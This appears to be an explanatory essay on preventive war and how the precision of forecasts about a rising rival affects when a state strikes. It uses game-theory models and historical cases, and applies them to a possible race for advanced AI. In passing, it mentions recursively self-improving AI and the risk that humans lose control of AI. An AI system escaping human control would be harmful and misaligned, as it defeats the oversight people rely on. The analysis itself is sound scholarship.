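# Forecast precision and the timing of preventive strikes against a rising rival

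## Preventive strikes, shifting power and forecast precision

A preventive strike is an attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, launched when the rival is not about to attack. A standard example in the study of war is Germany and Russia in July 1914. German leaders believed that Russian military power was growing dangerously. Even without invading, a stronger Russia could press harder in the Balkans, where its interests clashed with those of Germany's ally Austria-Hungary, and leaders in Berlin and Vienna feared that this pressure would destabilize the Austro-Hungarian Empire. Germany could run a serious risk of war while it was still relatively strong, or it could wait and see how much Russia would grow.

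Germany was in this sense the declining state, the side whose relative power observers expect to fall, and Russia the rising state. A power shift is a change in how a war between the two would probably end. The choice to strike or wait depends partly on how large a decline the state expects. A forecast's precision is how closely its probabilities cluster around the average. One staff officer might be certain that the chance of victory will fall from 80 per cent to 50, while another thinks it equally likely to stay at 80 or fall to 20. Both expect the same average decline, but the first forecast is more precise. Does greater precision make a state more likely to strike, less likely, or neither?

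### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A state launches a pre-emptive strike, unlike a preventive one, because it believes its rival is about to attack and wants to strike first. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, compared two states in this position to gunslingers. Each prefers living in peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff neither can credibly promise not to. Suppose a state wins with probability 0.6 if it attacks first and 0.4 if its rival does. If that gap of 0.2 is larger than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as a share of the value of what they are disputing, no division of the stakes is safe from a surprise attack. Fearon doubted that leaders often face this situation. The European powers had lived in peace with the same military technology before July 1914, and the advantage of striking first became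 a concern only late in the crisis.

He thought preventive motives were both more common and more important than pre-emptive ones. He cited the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who made the sweeping claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, then showed that both kinds of attack stem from shifts in power. When striking first brings a large advantage, a state that waits gives its rival the chance to do so, and power shifts against it almost overnight. In the preventive case the shift comes from economic growth or political development and can take years. Pre-emption therefore depends on a guess about what the rival will do next, while prevention depends on a forecast of how strong it will become. Writers sometimes confuse the two terms. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the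 forum LessWrong, warns of "pre-emptive war" in the period before one state builds superintelligence, though such a war would usually be preventive.

### Why a bargain should be cheaper than war

Wars destroy things, and both sides know this beforehand. In Fearon's example, two sides dispute $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each, and any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both than war. In general, if state A would defeat state B with probability p, and their costs of war are c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>, both are better off with any deal that gives A a share between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub> than with fighting. This result holds only if the two sides can divide the stakes and their leaders do not enjoy gambling.

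A rival's growth does not fully explain a war. The rising state wants to avoid an attack while it is weak, so it has reason to offer the declining state concessions now and more later. A full explanation must also show what prevents such a deal.

Fearon found two convincing answers. One is private information: a side knows something about its own strength or resolve that the other does not, and has reasons to bluff or conceal. The other is the commitment problem. No authority stands above states to enforce their agreements, so the rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future strength, and its promises today carry little weight. (Fearon allowed a third possibility, a prize that nobody can divide. Powell replied that a lottery could settle even such a prize without the costs of a war, so the real obstacle is again that the loser cannot bind itself to accept the result.)

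In 1914 Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans. But once Russia had grown stronger, Austria would have had to accept a somewhat more aggressive Russian policy, and Russia would have been drawn into pursuing one whatever its wider ambitions. Fearon thought such a deal so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. The declining state fights because, in his words, "it fears the peace it will have to accept" later, even if neither side is malicious or misreads the other. Game Theory 101's teaching page *Preventive War* describes the same choice as one between a costly but advantageous war today and an efficient but disadvantageous peace tomorrow.

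Fearon argued that fear of Russian growth made German leaders much more willing to risk war with Russia, but he did not claim that this fear caused the First World War by itself. German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would back down.

### The choice in two periods

A small model makes the commitment problem exact. Its numbers are illustrative and describe no actual pair of states.

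Two states divide a prize worth 1 today and another prize worth 1 tomorrow. If they fight, the winner takes the prize in every period that remains. The declining state wins a war with probability p today and p′ tomorrow, and war costs it k whenever it fights. War today is therefore worth 2p − k. In peace, the most that the rising state can give up today is the whole prize, worth 1. Tomorrow it will be stronger and will offer only just enough to make fighting pointless, which is p′ − k. The best peace on offer is worth 1 + p′ − k. The cost k appears on both sides and cancels, so the declining state fights when

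2p > 1 + p′.

The condition can be rewritten as p − p′ > 1 − p. War already gives the declining state an expected share of p, so a concession today can improve on war by at most 1 − p. If the state's chance of winning falls by more than that, no concession today can make up for the worse terms it will face later.

If p = 0.8 and k = 0.1, war today is worth 1.5 to the declining state. If p′ is 0.7, the declining state can expect 0.6 tomorrow, and the rising state keeps the peace by conceding 0.9 of the prize today. If p′ is 0.5, the declining state can expect only 0.4 tomorrow. It then fights, because even if the rising state conceded all of today's prize, the total would be 1.4, less than the 1.5 from war.

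If the rising state also loses 0.1 by fighting, war today leaves it with 0.3. A split of 0.8 to 0.2 in both periods would give the declining state 1.6 and the rising state 0.4, which is more than either would get from war. But both states can see today that the rising state will offer 0.4 tomorrow instead of the promised 0.8, and that the declining state will have to take it.

The simple condition depends on who gains from peace and on the short horizon. The cost of war cancels partly because the rising state keeps everything that peace saves tomorrow. If the declining state could claim that saving instead, it would receive p′ + 0.1 tomorrow, and with these numbers it would fight only if p′ fell below 0.4, rather than below 0.6 as in the simple condition. Fearon's own version has no final period, and each period is worth a fraction δ of the one before. Writing p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>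 for the rising state's odds before and after the shift, and c for the declining state's cost of war, he found that the declining state attacks when δp<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub> > c(1 − δ)². For very patient states the right-hand side is almost zero, so a small shift is enough. In Powell's version, war destroys a fraction d of everything the two states could ever divide, and for very patient states the condition becomes Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in the rising state's odds. A war that permanently destroyed a fifth of the stakes would then be worth fighting only over a shift of more than 25 percentage points. The size of a dangerous shift thus depends a good deal on how one counts the costs of war, but in all these versions the shift must be large and quick relative to those costs.

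Powell also described a way that preventive war can occur without a shift in power. A state may be able to deter its rival indefinitely but find that doing so costs more than one war to remove the threat. The forecast that matters in this case is the future cost of deterrence. In a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of keeping a lasting nuclear edge over the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

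### When only the average matters

Suppose the declining state no longer knows p′ for certain. Instead, p′ will be 0.2 or 0.8 with equal chance, and the state must decide today without learning more. Its chance of winning today is 0.8, so either the rival does not rise or it rises sharply. Tomorrow's settlement is worth 0.1 to the state if p′ is 0.2 and 0.7 if p′ is 0.8, or 0.4 on average. A certain p′ of 0.5 gave the same value, so the decision is the same.

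| Forecast of p′ | War today | Best peace on offer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for certain | 1.5 | 1.4 | Fight |
| 0.2 or 0.8, equal chance | 1.5 | 1.4 on average | Fight |
| 0.7 for certain | 1.5 | 1.6 | Peace |
| 0.5 or 0.9, equal chance | 1.5 | 1.6 on average | Peace |

As long as p′ stays above k, the value of peace rises linearly with p′, so a gain in the good case offsets an equal loss in the bad one. A vague forecast should therefore not be mistaken for a mild one. In this model, a state that thinks the shift could be harmless or disastrous has as much reason to strike as one that is certain of the average outcome. The result does not hold if p′ can fall below k, because the declining state would then choose not to fight tomorrow, and its payoff would be zero rather than negative.

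Precision can therefore matter only through something the benchmark leaves out, most obviously learning. If the state can find out which world it is in while a strike is still possible, waiting has an option value that it would not have under a certain forecast. Attitudes to risk and ambiguity could also make precision matter. A leader who dislikes ambiguity, meaning odds that nobody can state with confidence, may plan for the worst branch, and peace is worth only 1.1 if 0.2 is certain. It is harder to say whether disliking risk favors war or peace, because war is also a gamble.

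The rising state's beliefs also matter because they determine what it offers. Suppose it expects p′ to be 0.7 and offers 0.9 of the prize today, while the declining state expects p′ to be 0.65 and needs 0.95. They fight even though there is a bargain that both would prefer to war.

### What a forecast can be sharp or vague about

"How precise is the forecast?" turns out to be four questions, and the answers can differ.

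The rival's rise may not happen. The forecast that gave equal chances to 0.2 and 0.8 was vague about whether it would, since it allowed only for no shift or a very large one.

A state can be sure that a rival will overtake it without knowing whether that will take two years or fifteen. The two-period model cannot represent this uncertainty because it has only one future period. Real states have a limited window in which a strike could still stop the rival's rise with bearable losses, and a state that does not know when that window closes does not know how long it can wait to learn more.

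The size of a power shift is also distinct from the precision of the forecast. In the example, the threshold between peace and war is p′ = 0.6. A forecast that puts p′ between 0.3 and 0.5 is fairly vague, but it settles whether there will be war because the whole range is below the threshold. A forecast of 0.55 to 0.65 is much more precise but leaves the question open because the range includes the threshold.

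Finally, the rival's lead may be brief or lasting. A declining state that expects to catch up has fewer years of weakness to fear, but the length of the lead hardly matters if the rival can use even a short one to set the terms between them permanently.

The effect of uncertainty also depends on whether both sides share it. When neither side knows how power will shift, for example because both depend on a technology that nobody yet understands, the rising state has no secret to reveal, and only time or research will improve the forecast. When one side knows more, it could in principle tell the other. In February 1904, when Japan decided to attack Russia, the Japanese chief of staff put the chance of victory at one half, provided that the attack began at once, while Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. Japan had much better intelligence about the forces in the region, but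 it could not use that knowledge to extract concessions, because the Russians had no reason to believe mere announcements and a detailed account of the plan would have spoiled it. A rising state that fears a preventive strike has the opposite temptation, to understate its growth. In Fearon's bargaining model, statements that carry no penalty for the state making them do not change the risk of war.

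Better knowledge of a rival does not always make war less likely. Powell's example is Britain before the Second World War, when the British were less certain of Hitler's aims than of his strength. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the Foreign Office, advised against rushing to conclusions about further expansion. By late August 1939 the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, could see no way of accommodating Hitler. On Powell's account, war came because Britain grew more certain that it faced an opponent it would rather fight than satisfy.

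### Advanced AI and the five positions

Advanced AI has revived these questions because some analysts think it could shift power between states unusually fast. Discussion usually starts with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, though definitions vary. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe the fear that AI systems will help build better AI systems, which will help build still better ones, until a modest lead becomes a very large one. In the extreme case, the leader would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival. Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint* that it is far from clear such an advantage is possible, since its holder would have to reduce the expected harm from nuclear retaliation below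 a disastrous level. They add that foreign governments may still act out of fear of it. But rivals of the United States could doubt that the advantage is achievable, that America is on course to get it, that America would use it to threaten their survival, or that it would last. Rendall and colleagues give further reasons why a preventive war may not happen. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. They do not rule out such a war, and think it more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly.

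There are five competing views on how forecast precision affects the decision to strike. One holds that a vague forecast favours waiting, because the state may learn that the danger is smaller than it feared. Another is that a sharp forecast only delays the strike until the last moment at which it could still work. A third is that a vague forecast is more dangerous, because a state that does not know when its chance to strike will end may be afraid to wait. A more hopeful view is that a shift both sides see coming gives them time to deter an attack or negotiate terms. The sceptical view is that precision matters little compared with other factors, such as whether a strike would succeed and what the war would cost.

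## The case for waiting when the forecast is vague

The case for waiting is that a government can still attack next year if it holds back now, but it cannot undo an attack. When the forecast of a rival's rise is vague, much evidence has yet to arrive, and some of it may show that the rival will not rise or that its rise would do little harm.

In *Striking First*, published shortly before the United States invaded Iraq, the political scientist Richard Betts (2003) argued that those who want to strike carry the burden of proof, because the losses from starting a war are certain while the chance that the enemy will eventually attack is always below 100 per cent. Conflicts also cool with time. In the early 1950s the US navy secretary, a senator and a general promoted an attack on the Soviet Union, and some people compared Stalin with the Hitler of 1936, but Stalin died within a few years. In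 the 1960s American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities, but by the early 1970s Mao had become a tacit ally against Moscow.

The Soviet Union and China both kept growing, but the alarming forecasts were wrong about what they would do with their strength. A forecast can therefore be vague about a rival's intentions even when the rival's growth is fairly certain, and waiting can help when either is uncertain.

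Two cases that ended well do not prove that waiting was the better choice at the time. But France did not attack when Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, and Betts called this the best example imaginable in favour of preventive war. He doubted that a war then would have settled Germany's grievances or its disproportionate power. Still, nobody in 1936 thought another great war inevitable, so France was waiting under a vague forecast, and it suffered terribly as a result.

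Another argument for delay is that people know little about a war before it begins. In *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle*, the economist John Quiggin (2004) pointed out that any estimate of a project leaves things out. Surprises are generally unpleasant, so the estimate tends to be too optimistic, and more so when people understand the project less. The results of waiting a few months are much easier to describe, because the threat either gets worse or fades. In March 2003 the alternative to invading Iraq was to let the United Nations inspectors under Hans Blix finish their work. Advocates of invasion objected that troops could not fight in the summer or stand by in Kuwait until autumn. A year and a half later, these reasons seemed trivial to Quiggin.

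One of Quiggin's readers replied that the status quo has unknowns too, and that President Bush saw them in a possible link between Iraqi weapons and terrorists. This objection is stronger when the wait is longer. Quiggin's claim was about waiting months, whereas a power shift may take years.

### What an investor gains by waiting

Economists worked out the value of delay for a decision with much lower stakes, business investment. Ben Bernanke wanted to explain why it swings so sharply over the economic cycle. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), a working paper that became a journal article in 1983, he assumed that a firm cannot undo an investment and that news about its returns keeps arriving. Most earlier theories had distinguished what an investor already knows from what it will learn only after investing. Bernanke added a third category, what the investor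 can learn by waiting.

Suppose a firm can build a plant for 100 today or 110 next year. By next year it will know whether the plant is worth 180 or 60, which are equally likely. If it builds now, it gets a plant worth 120 on average and gains 20. If it waits, it builds only if the plant is worth 180, so it gains 70 half the time, or 35 on average. The firm should wait, even though building today would be profitable.

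Bernanke's rule is to commit only if delay costs more than the expected regret, which is the chance that news will reveal a mistake multiplied by the size of that mistake. Delay costs this firm 10. If it builds now, there is a one-half chance that a plant it paid 110 for will be worth only 60, a mistake of 50. The expected regret is therefore 25, so under the rule the firm should wait.

That calculation does not include the value of the good outcome. If the successful plant were worth 280 instead of 180, both plans would gain 50 on average and waiting would still be better by 15. If the failed plant were worth 95 instead of 60, the expected regret would drop to 7.5 and the firm should build at once. Bernanke called this the bad news principle, meaning that for a given current return, only the severity of possible bad news affects willingness to invest now. Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's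 "Bad News Principle"*, explains that good news drops out because investors collect the profits once it arrives, whether they built early or waited. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, whose 1994 book surveys this field, show the principle in a two-period model, and Maoz extends it to a project whose profits rise and fall over many periods.

Bernanke also separated how good a forecast looks from how precise it is. He represented the investor's beliefs as an urn of white and black marbles, in which the share of white marbles is the estimated chance of success and each new observation adds a marble. An urn with 3 white marbles out of 5 and an urn with 300 out of 500 both give an estimate of 60 per cent, but one more black marble lowers the first estimate to 50 per cent and the second to 59.9. The investor with the small urn has more to learn from another year of observation, and Bernanke showed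 that such an investor should commit less today. The result does not depend on a dislike of risk, since even an investor who likes risk would want to see the next marble before paying.

He added that uncertainty affects the decision only if it is likely to shrink soon, because otherwise waiting has no benefit to offset its drawbacks.

### From investment to war

In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck explains that waiting is valuable when investors cannot recover the money they spend and can delay spending it. A preventive strike likewise cannot be undone and can be delayed. A pre-emptive strike usually cannot be delayed, because a state that expects an attack tomorrow has no time to collect evidence.

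Under *Posner and Becker Comedy Gold* (2004), a Crooked Timber blog post about the judge Richard Posner's defence of preventive war, a commenter called "dsquared" wrote that starting a war is "an irreversible project", so starting one now gives up the chance to start it later, perhaps on better terms. Eric Posner and Alan Sykes (2005), in *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum*, modelled the decision to use force against "rogue" states and argued that the law should, under certain conditions, allow more than self-defence against an imminent threat. That would permit earlier strikes, so it doesn't support the case for waiting. Gauthier, in *The Risk of War*, applies option theory to a contest between two countries, in which one can seize a shared resource whose value moves at random and the other can go to war over it. Gauthier derives the best strategy for both, in which the resource's price triggers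 the seizure.

A much simpler model, again with illustrative numbers, can show how learning changes the choice to strike. In this model, 1 is the best outcome the declining state could hope for and 0 is a very bad one.

- A strike today is worth 0.40.
- Peace in which the feared rise never comes is worth 0.70.
- Peace in which the rival overtakes the state is worth 0.10.
- A late strike, made after the truth is out, is worth 0.30.

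The rise is "real" if the rival will become strong and hostile enough to leave the state with only 0.10. The chance of this is q.

First suppose that the state will learn nothing until it is too late to act. Waiting gives it 0.70 with probability 1 − q and 0.10 with probability q, for an expected payoff of 0.7 − 0.6q. Striking gives it 0.40, which is higher when q is above 0.5, so the state strikes if it thinks the rise is more likely than not.

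The state may instead learn whether the rise is real while it can still strike. If the rise is real, the state strikes late and gets 0.30 instead of 0.10. Waiting is then worth 0.7 − 0.4q, and the state strikes today only if q is above 0.75.

| Chance that the rise is real | Strike today | Wait, learning nothing in time | Wait, learning in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
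| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

The option value of waiting is what the state gains by keeping the choice open until it knows more. At q = 0.6, a state that will learn nothing does best by striking and gets 0.40. A state that will learn in time does better by waiting and gets 0.46, so the option is worth 0.06. Its value peaks at 0.10 when q = 0.5, where the uninformed state does equally well by striking or waiting, and falls to zero at q = 0.75.

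Bernanke's rule gives the same threshold. If the rise is real, waiting loses the state 0.10, because a late strike is worth that much less than an early one. If the rise is not real, which is the bad news for a striker, an early strike is unnecessary and loses 0.30. The state should therefore strike today only when 0.10q is greater than 0.30(1 − q), which means q must be above 0.75.

Precision can change the decision even when the average forecast stays the same. A state that is certain waiting will leave it with 0.34 strikes today, because striking is worth 0.40 and it has nothing to learn. A second state puts the chance of a real rise, q, at 0.6. Waiting without news is also worth 0.34 to it on average, but if it will learn the truth in time, it should wait. This is the previous section's benchmark with learning added. Precision changes the decision only when q is between 0.5 and 0.75,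 since both states would wait below that range and strike above it.

By the bad news principle, the threshold of 0.75 does not depend on how bad it would be for the rival to overtake the state, as long as the state is sure to learn in time. If the 0.10 were zero, or far below zero, the state should still wait at q = 0.6, because it never experiences that outcome. Without learning, replacing the 0.10 with zero lowers the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.43. A government can therefore be deeply alarmed by a possible future and still have good reason to wait, if it trusts itself to see that future coming.

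Quiggin's worry that war plans are too optimistic also supports waiting. If planners overrate both strikes by 0.05, the true thresholds are about 0.58 and 0.78.

### The rival's lead may be irreversible too

The reader who wrote about option value also defended early action on climate change in a comment on Quiggin's post. If countries cut emissions unnecessarily, they can go back to burning coal, but if London sinks beneath the sea, nobody can bring it back. A declining state can use that reasoning against the advice to wait, because once a rival has a lasting advantage, the state's loss of position is as irreversible as a war. A decisive strategic advantage would be the extreme case.

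This objection is right about irreversibility, and the model already allows for it, since a state that falls to 0.10 cannot recover. Waiting is worth more than the uninformed gamble because a state that learns the worst can still strike late. The late strike is the state's only protection in the model, so waiting is no longer protected if that strike loses its value.

When a late strike is worth between 0.10 and 0.40, the threshold is 0.30 divided by the difference between 0.70 and the late strike's value. The threshold is 0.75 if the late strike is worth 0.30, 0.6 if it is worth 0.20, and back at 0.5 if it is worth 0.10. If it is worth less than 0.10, the threshold stays at 0.5, because a state that learns the truth would rather accept 0.10 than strike late. The news then doesn't change what the state does, so waiting is worth 0.7 − 0.6q, as if the news had never come.

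The case for waiting is also weaker if the news may come too late. With an even chance of learning in time, the threshold is 0.6. The harm from the rival's rise now affects the threshold again, because the state may have to suffer it. Suppose a leader values the rival's rule at −2 on this scale. The threshold would still be 0.75 if the news were certain to come in time, but a one-in-ten chance that it comes too late lowers the threshold to about 0.48.

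Irreversibility alone does not settle whether to wait, because striking needlessly and waiting too long are both permanent mistakes. The declining state also has to know whether evidence will arrive soon and whether it could still act on that evidence. Both conditions may well hold for a slow rise, such as the growth of an army that spies can count. It is much harder to say whether they would hold for advanced AI.

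### Hedging

A state that waits can still hedge by taking measures short of war that limit the harm if the rival's rise turns out to be real. Scholars of international relations often use "hedging" to describe smaller states that avoid choosing between great powers. Haacke and Ciorciari (2022), in *Hedging as Risk Management*, report a growing consensus that hedging is a form of risk management, though the concept's boundaries remain in dispute.

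In the model, a hedge can raise the 0.10. If better defences leave the state with 0.30 even after the rival overtakes it, waiting is worth 0.7 − 0.4q whether or not the state learns anything. The threshold is again 0.75, this time without help from a late strike. If the hedge leaves the state with 0.40 or more, no forecast justifies a strike today. Hedges use resources even when the danger never comes. A hedge that takes 0.05 off both peaceful outcomes, leaving 0.65 and 0.25, gives a threshold of about 0.63, which is lower than 0.75 but still higher than 0.5. Hedging also avoids the main objection to waiting, because it works even if the truth does not emerge in time.

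Writing for RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a hedge of this kind for the United States in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They warn against an all-out race driven by the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's rapidly changing AI-enabled military capabilities, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. The aim is to avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes and to keep as many long-term options open as possible. The strategy suits a vague forecast because it does not require anyone to predict when AGI will arrive or who will build it. How far it would help depends on how much harm resilience could prevent if a rival pulled far ahead, which nobody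 has measured.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND analyst Michael Mazarr proposes that both sides pursue mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. A state can build resilience alone, but mutual restraint also depends on what the rival does.

A hedge may also improve the forecast. Rising states have a strong motive to act friendly while they are weak, because open hostility would bring opposition before they could withstand it. Yoder explains in *The Uncertainty of Decline* that, in the conventional view, observers can therefore learn little about a rising state's real aims from its cooperation. On this view, the declining state remains uncertain however long it waits, and some theorists conclude that preventive war is often unavoidable even between states with compatible goals.

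*Hedging for Better Bets* (Yoder 2019) models a declining state that can use limited containment against a rising one. Containment short of war reduces a hostile rising state's incentive to feign friendship, roughly because pretending no longer lets it grow unchecked. With fewer hostile states pretending, cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. In the model, that evidence is enough to dissuade the declining state from war even when power is shifting a great deal.

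A simple calculation, which is not Yoder's, illustrates how strong the effect could be. Suppose the rival will certainly grow, has a 0.6 chance of being hostile, and always cooperates if friendly. If every hostile rival also cooperates, cooperation reveals nothing and the chance of hostility stays at 0.6. If containment leaves only a quarter of hostile rivals still cooperating, the chance that a cooperating rival is hostile falls to about 0.27. In the waiting model, the state's payoff is 0.70 with a friendly rival and 0.30 after a late strike against an openly hostile one. Waiting is then worth 0.34 without containment and 0.43 with it, compared with 0.40 for striking today. Containment therefore makes waiting the better choice, as long as it lowers the state's payoff by less than 0.03.

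Hedging also has drawbacks. Yoder finds that power shifts promote limited competition even among states whose goals are compatible, so two countries with no real quarrel may spend years containing each other. In *Putting Yourself Out There*, Schram and Yoder argue that the availability and use of limited conflict can forestall a larger one and help adversaries build trust, contrary to policymakers' common fear that low-level conflict will escalate. Both studies rely on formal models, which cannot show how often real governments would interpret containment as intended.

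Yoder also concludes that preventive war remains rational only in a bargaining setting where the declining state knows that the rising state's goals are incompatible with its own. The declining state hedges while it is uncertain about the rising state's intentions, and war becomes rational once that uncertainty has gone. Powell's account of Britain's course from 1938 to 1939 fits this pattern.

### What governments do with a distant threat

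If vague threats favour delay, we would expect governments that face them to put off confrontation often. David Edelstein's *Over the Horizon* (2017), a study of past rising powers, finds that leaders do this. Edelstein calls their problem a now-or-later dilemma. A state can take on the burden of constraining a rival now, or it can cooperate for the moment and perhaps face a heavier burden later. Leaders tend to put off dealing with long-term threats and hope to benefit from short-term cooperation. According to a review published by the Modern War Institute, *David M. Edelstein, Over The Horizon*, he accepts that preventive wars happen but argues that they are rarer than theory predicts.

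Britain and Germany in the 1920s are one of Edelstein's cases. Britain had to decide whether to constrain Germany, which wanted to revise the peace settlement, or leave the problem for later. Germany had to decide how soon to press its claims. He argues that Britain focused on its immediate economic problems and that the two countries cooperated more than one might have expected.

This is evidence that vague, distant threats and delay go together, but it does not show that option value is the reason. Edelstein explains a great deal by leaders' time horizons, meaning how much they care about the future compared with the present. A leader who cares mostly about this year's economy will put off a confrontation even if waiting will teach nothing. An investor in Bernanke's sense waits for news, and should use the delay to look for it. To tell these two motives apart, a historian would have to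 ask whether the government that waited also spent money on intelligence, prepared for the worse outcome and set a date to reconsider. Britain, as Edelstein describes it, was too preoccupied to address the long-term threat, which resembles procrastination more than an effort to gain information.

The rising state can also work to keep the forecast vague. The Takshashila Institution's *Why Great Powers Procrastinate*, an Indian essay on Edelstein's book, describes uncertainty as something a rising power is wise to encourage. Deng Xiaoping advised China to hide its capabilities and bide its time. While a rising power behaves that way, established powers think about the short-term gains from cooperation, and they start to compete when it becomes assertive. A declining state that waits for evidence should therefore expect its rival to delay some of that evidence, and should value waiting less.

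Governments may stay calm about advanced AI partly out of disbelief, which Rendall and colleagues count among the reasons a preventive war may not happen. But disbelief may also lead governments to underestimate the danger that humans lose control of AI altogether.

A leader who dismisses superintelligence as science fiction, however, has a low forecast of it rather than a vague one. At q = 0.05, waiting is worth 0.67 even if no news will ever come, and option value hardly affects the decision. For a leader who takes the prospect seriously and puts the chance at 0.6, it does matter whether the evidence will arrive in time. Rendall and colleagues also write that this evidence is poor because nobody can count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles, and current assessments are imprecise and often inaccurate.

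A state might still risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Rendall and colleagues think this is more likely if the rival's AI is visibly improving itself. In the waiting model, discovering this would move q close to 1. A government that had put off a strike would then have to choose between attacking late, which yields 0.30, and accepting the outcome it had feared from the start, which yields 0.10.

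## The case that a sharp forecast leads to a strike at the last moment

In the waiting model, a government strikes late if it learns in time that its rival's rise is real. Good information therefore leads governments to spare some rivals and attack others. The second position on forecast precision starts with the rivals that are attacked. A government that is worried but has no date in mind can put off its decision every year for decades. Once it has a date, it can delay only until then.

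### A window with a known closing date

Suppose a declining state knows it has exactly ten more years in which it can stop its rival. After that, the rival will be too strong to attack without unbearable losses. As illustrative values, a strike today is worth zero to the declining state and each year of peace is worth 0.02. If the ten years pass without a strike, the state loses 0.30, which is how much worse it is to be overtaken than to have fought.

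| Plan | Value of peace before the strike or closing date | Loss from being overtaken | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike today | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strike at the end of year 5 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Strike at the end of year 10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Never strike | 0.20 | −0.30 | −0.10 |

The best plan is to keep the peace for ten years and attack just before the closing date. Until then, each year of delay adds 0.02 and risks nothing. Waiting one more year after that would still add 0.02 but would lose 0.30.

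A more distant date postpones the strike without making it less likely. If the window closes in year 30, never striking is worth 0.30, which is more than an attack today is worth, but an attack at the end of year 30 is worth 0.60. Striking just before the window closes is worth 0.30 more than never striking, however distant the date. A state that knew only that the window would close sometime in the next 30 years could not time its strike this way, because any year might be the last.

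The result assumes that a strike works as well in year 10 as it does today, but a real strike would probably become harder as the rival grew. If the strike loses less than 0.02 of its value each year, the state still waits. If it loses 0.005 a year for seven years and then 0.05 in the eighth, the state strikes at the end of year 7, even though an attack would remain possible for three more years. The last moment comes when waiting another year would reduce the strike's value by more than a year of peace is worth, which may be well before a strike becomes impossible.

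### Why better news can mean more strikes

In the known-date model, the state is certain that its rival will overtake it. A state that doubts this can learn whether the rise is real. In the waiting model, a state strikes today if the probability that the rise is real, q, is above 0.5. That threshold rises to 0.75 if the state will learn the truth in time to still attack a rival whose rise is real.

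| Chance that the rise is real | Chance of a strike if the state learns nothing in time | Chance of a strike if it learns the truth in time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

The better forecast raises the chance of a strike from 0 to 0.4 when q = 0.4, but lowers it from 1 to 0.6 when q = 0.6. When q is above 0.75, the better forecast makes no difference, because the state attacks before the news arrives.

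A government cannot expect good evidence to move its estimate in a particular direction. If it expected next year's reports to raise the estimate, it should raise the estimate now. Better evidence may therefore raise or lower the estimate, but the possible new estimates average to the present one. For example, a state with an estimate of 0.4 that learns the truth will move to 1 with probability 0.4 and to 0 with probability 0.6, which still averages 0.4. The evidence can change the state's decision only by raising an estimate that was too low for a strike or lowering one that was high enough.

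If every value of q between 0 and 1 were equally common, uninformed states would strike in 50 per cent of cases and states informed in time in about 53 per cent. But uninformed states would attack a rival that was never going to rise in 12.5 per cent of cases, and informed states would do so in only about 3 per cent.

A more informative but still incomplete report can make a strike more likely than full information would. Suppose a state at q = 0.4 is about to receive a report that will move q to either 0.7 or 0.1, with equal chances, and expects no further news before the window closes. If q rises to 0.7, peace is worth 0.28 and a late strike 0.30, so the state attacks. The chance of a strike is therefore 0.5, compared with 0.4 if the state had learned everything, and three in ten strikes made after the partial report would be mistakes. The report raises the state's expected payoff only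 from 0.46 to 0.47.

### Wars that begin after a delay

The known-date model leaves out bargaining, and a rising state would presumably offer something to avoid an attack. Krainin (2015) derived a sufficient condition for preventive war, which implies that relatively slow shifts in power can cause war if they persist, and that a shift that causes war may do so only after some delay. Krainin presents the result as a link between bargaining models, which explain preventive war by the commitment problem, and power transition theory, an older tradition that emphasises long-term changes in states' relative power.

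A longer version of the two-period model shows how both things can happen. It is a simplification with illustrative numbers and not Krainin's own model. Suppose that war costs each side k in every period that remains, instead of once. The declining state's chance of winning is p now and p′ in the next period, and n periods remain after the present one. The declining state fights now when

n(p − p′) > 1 − p + k.

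The left side is what the state loses by fighting one period later, summed over all the periods the winner would hold the prize. The right side is the most a concession today can offer beyond what war would yield. With p = 0.8 and k = 0.1, the right side is 0.3. If only one period remains after this one, the state's chance of winning must drop by more than 30 percentage points to cause a war. If 20 remain, a drop of more than 1.5 points is enough. A slow decline can therefore be as dangerous as a sudden one when the prize lasts a long time.

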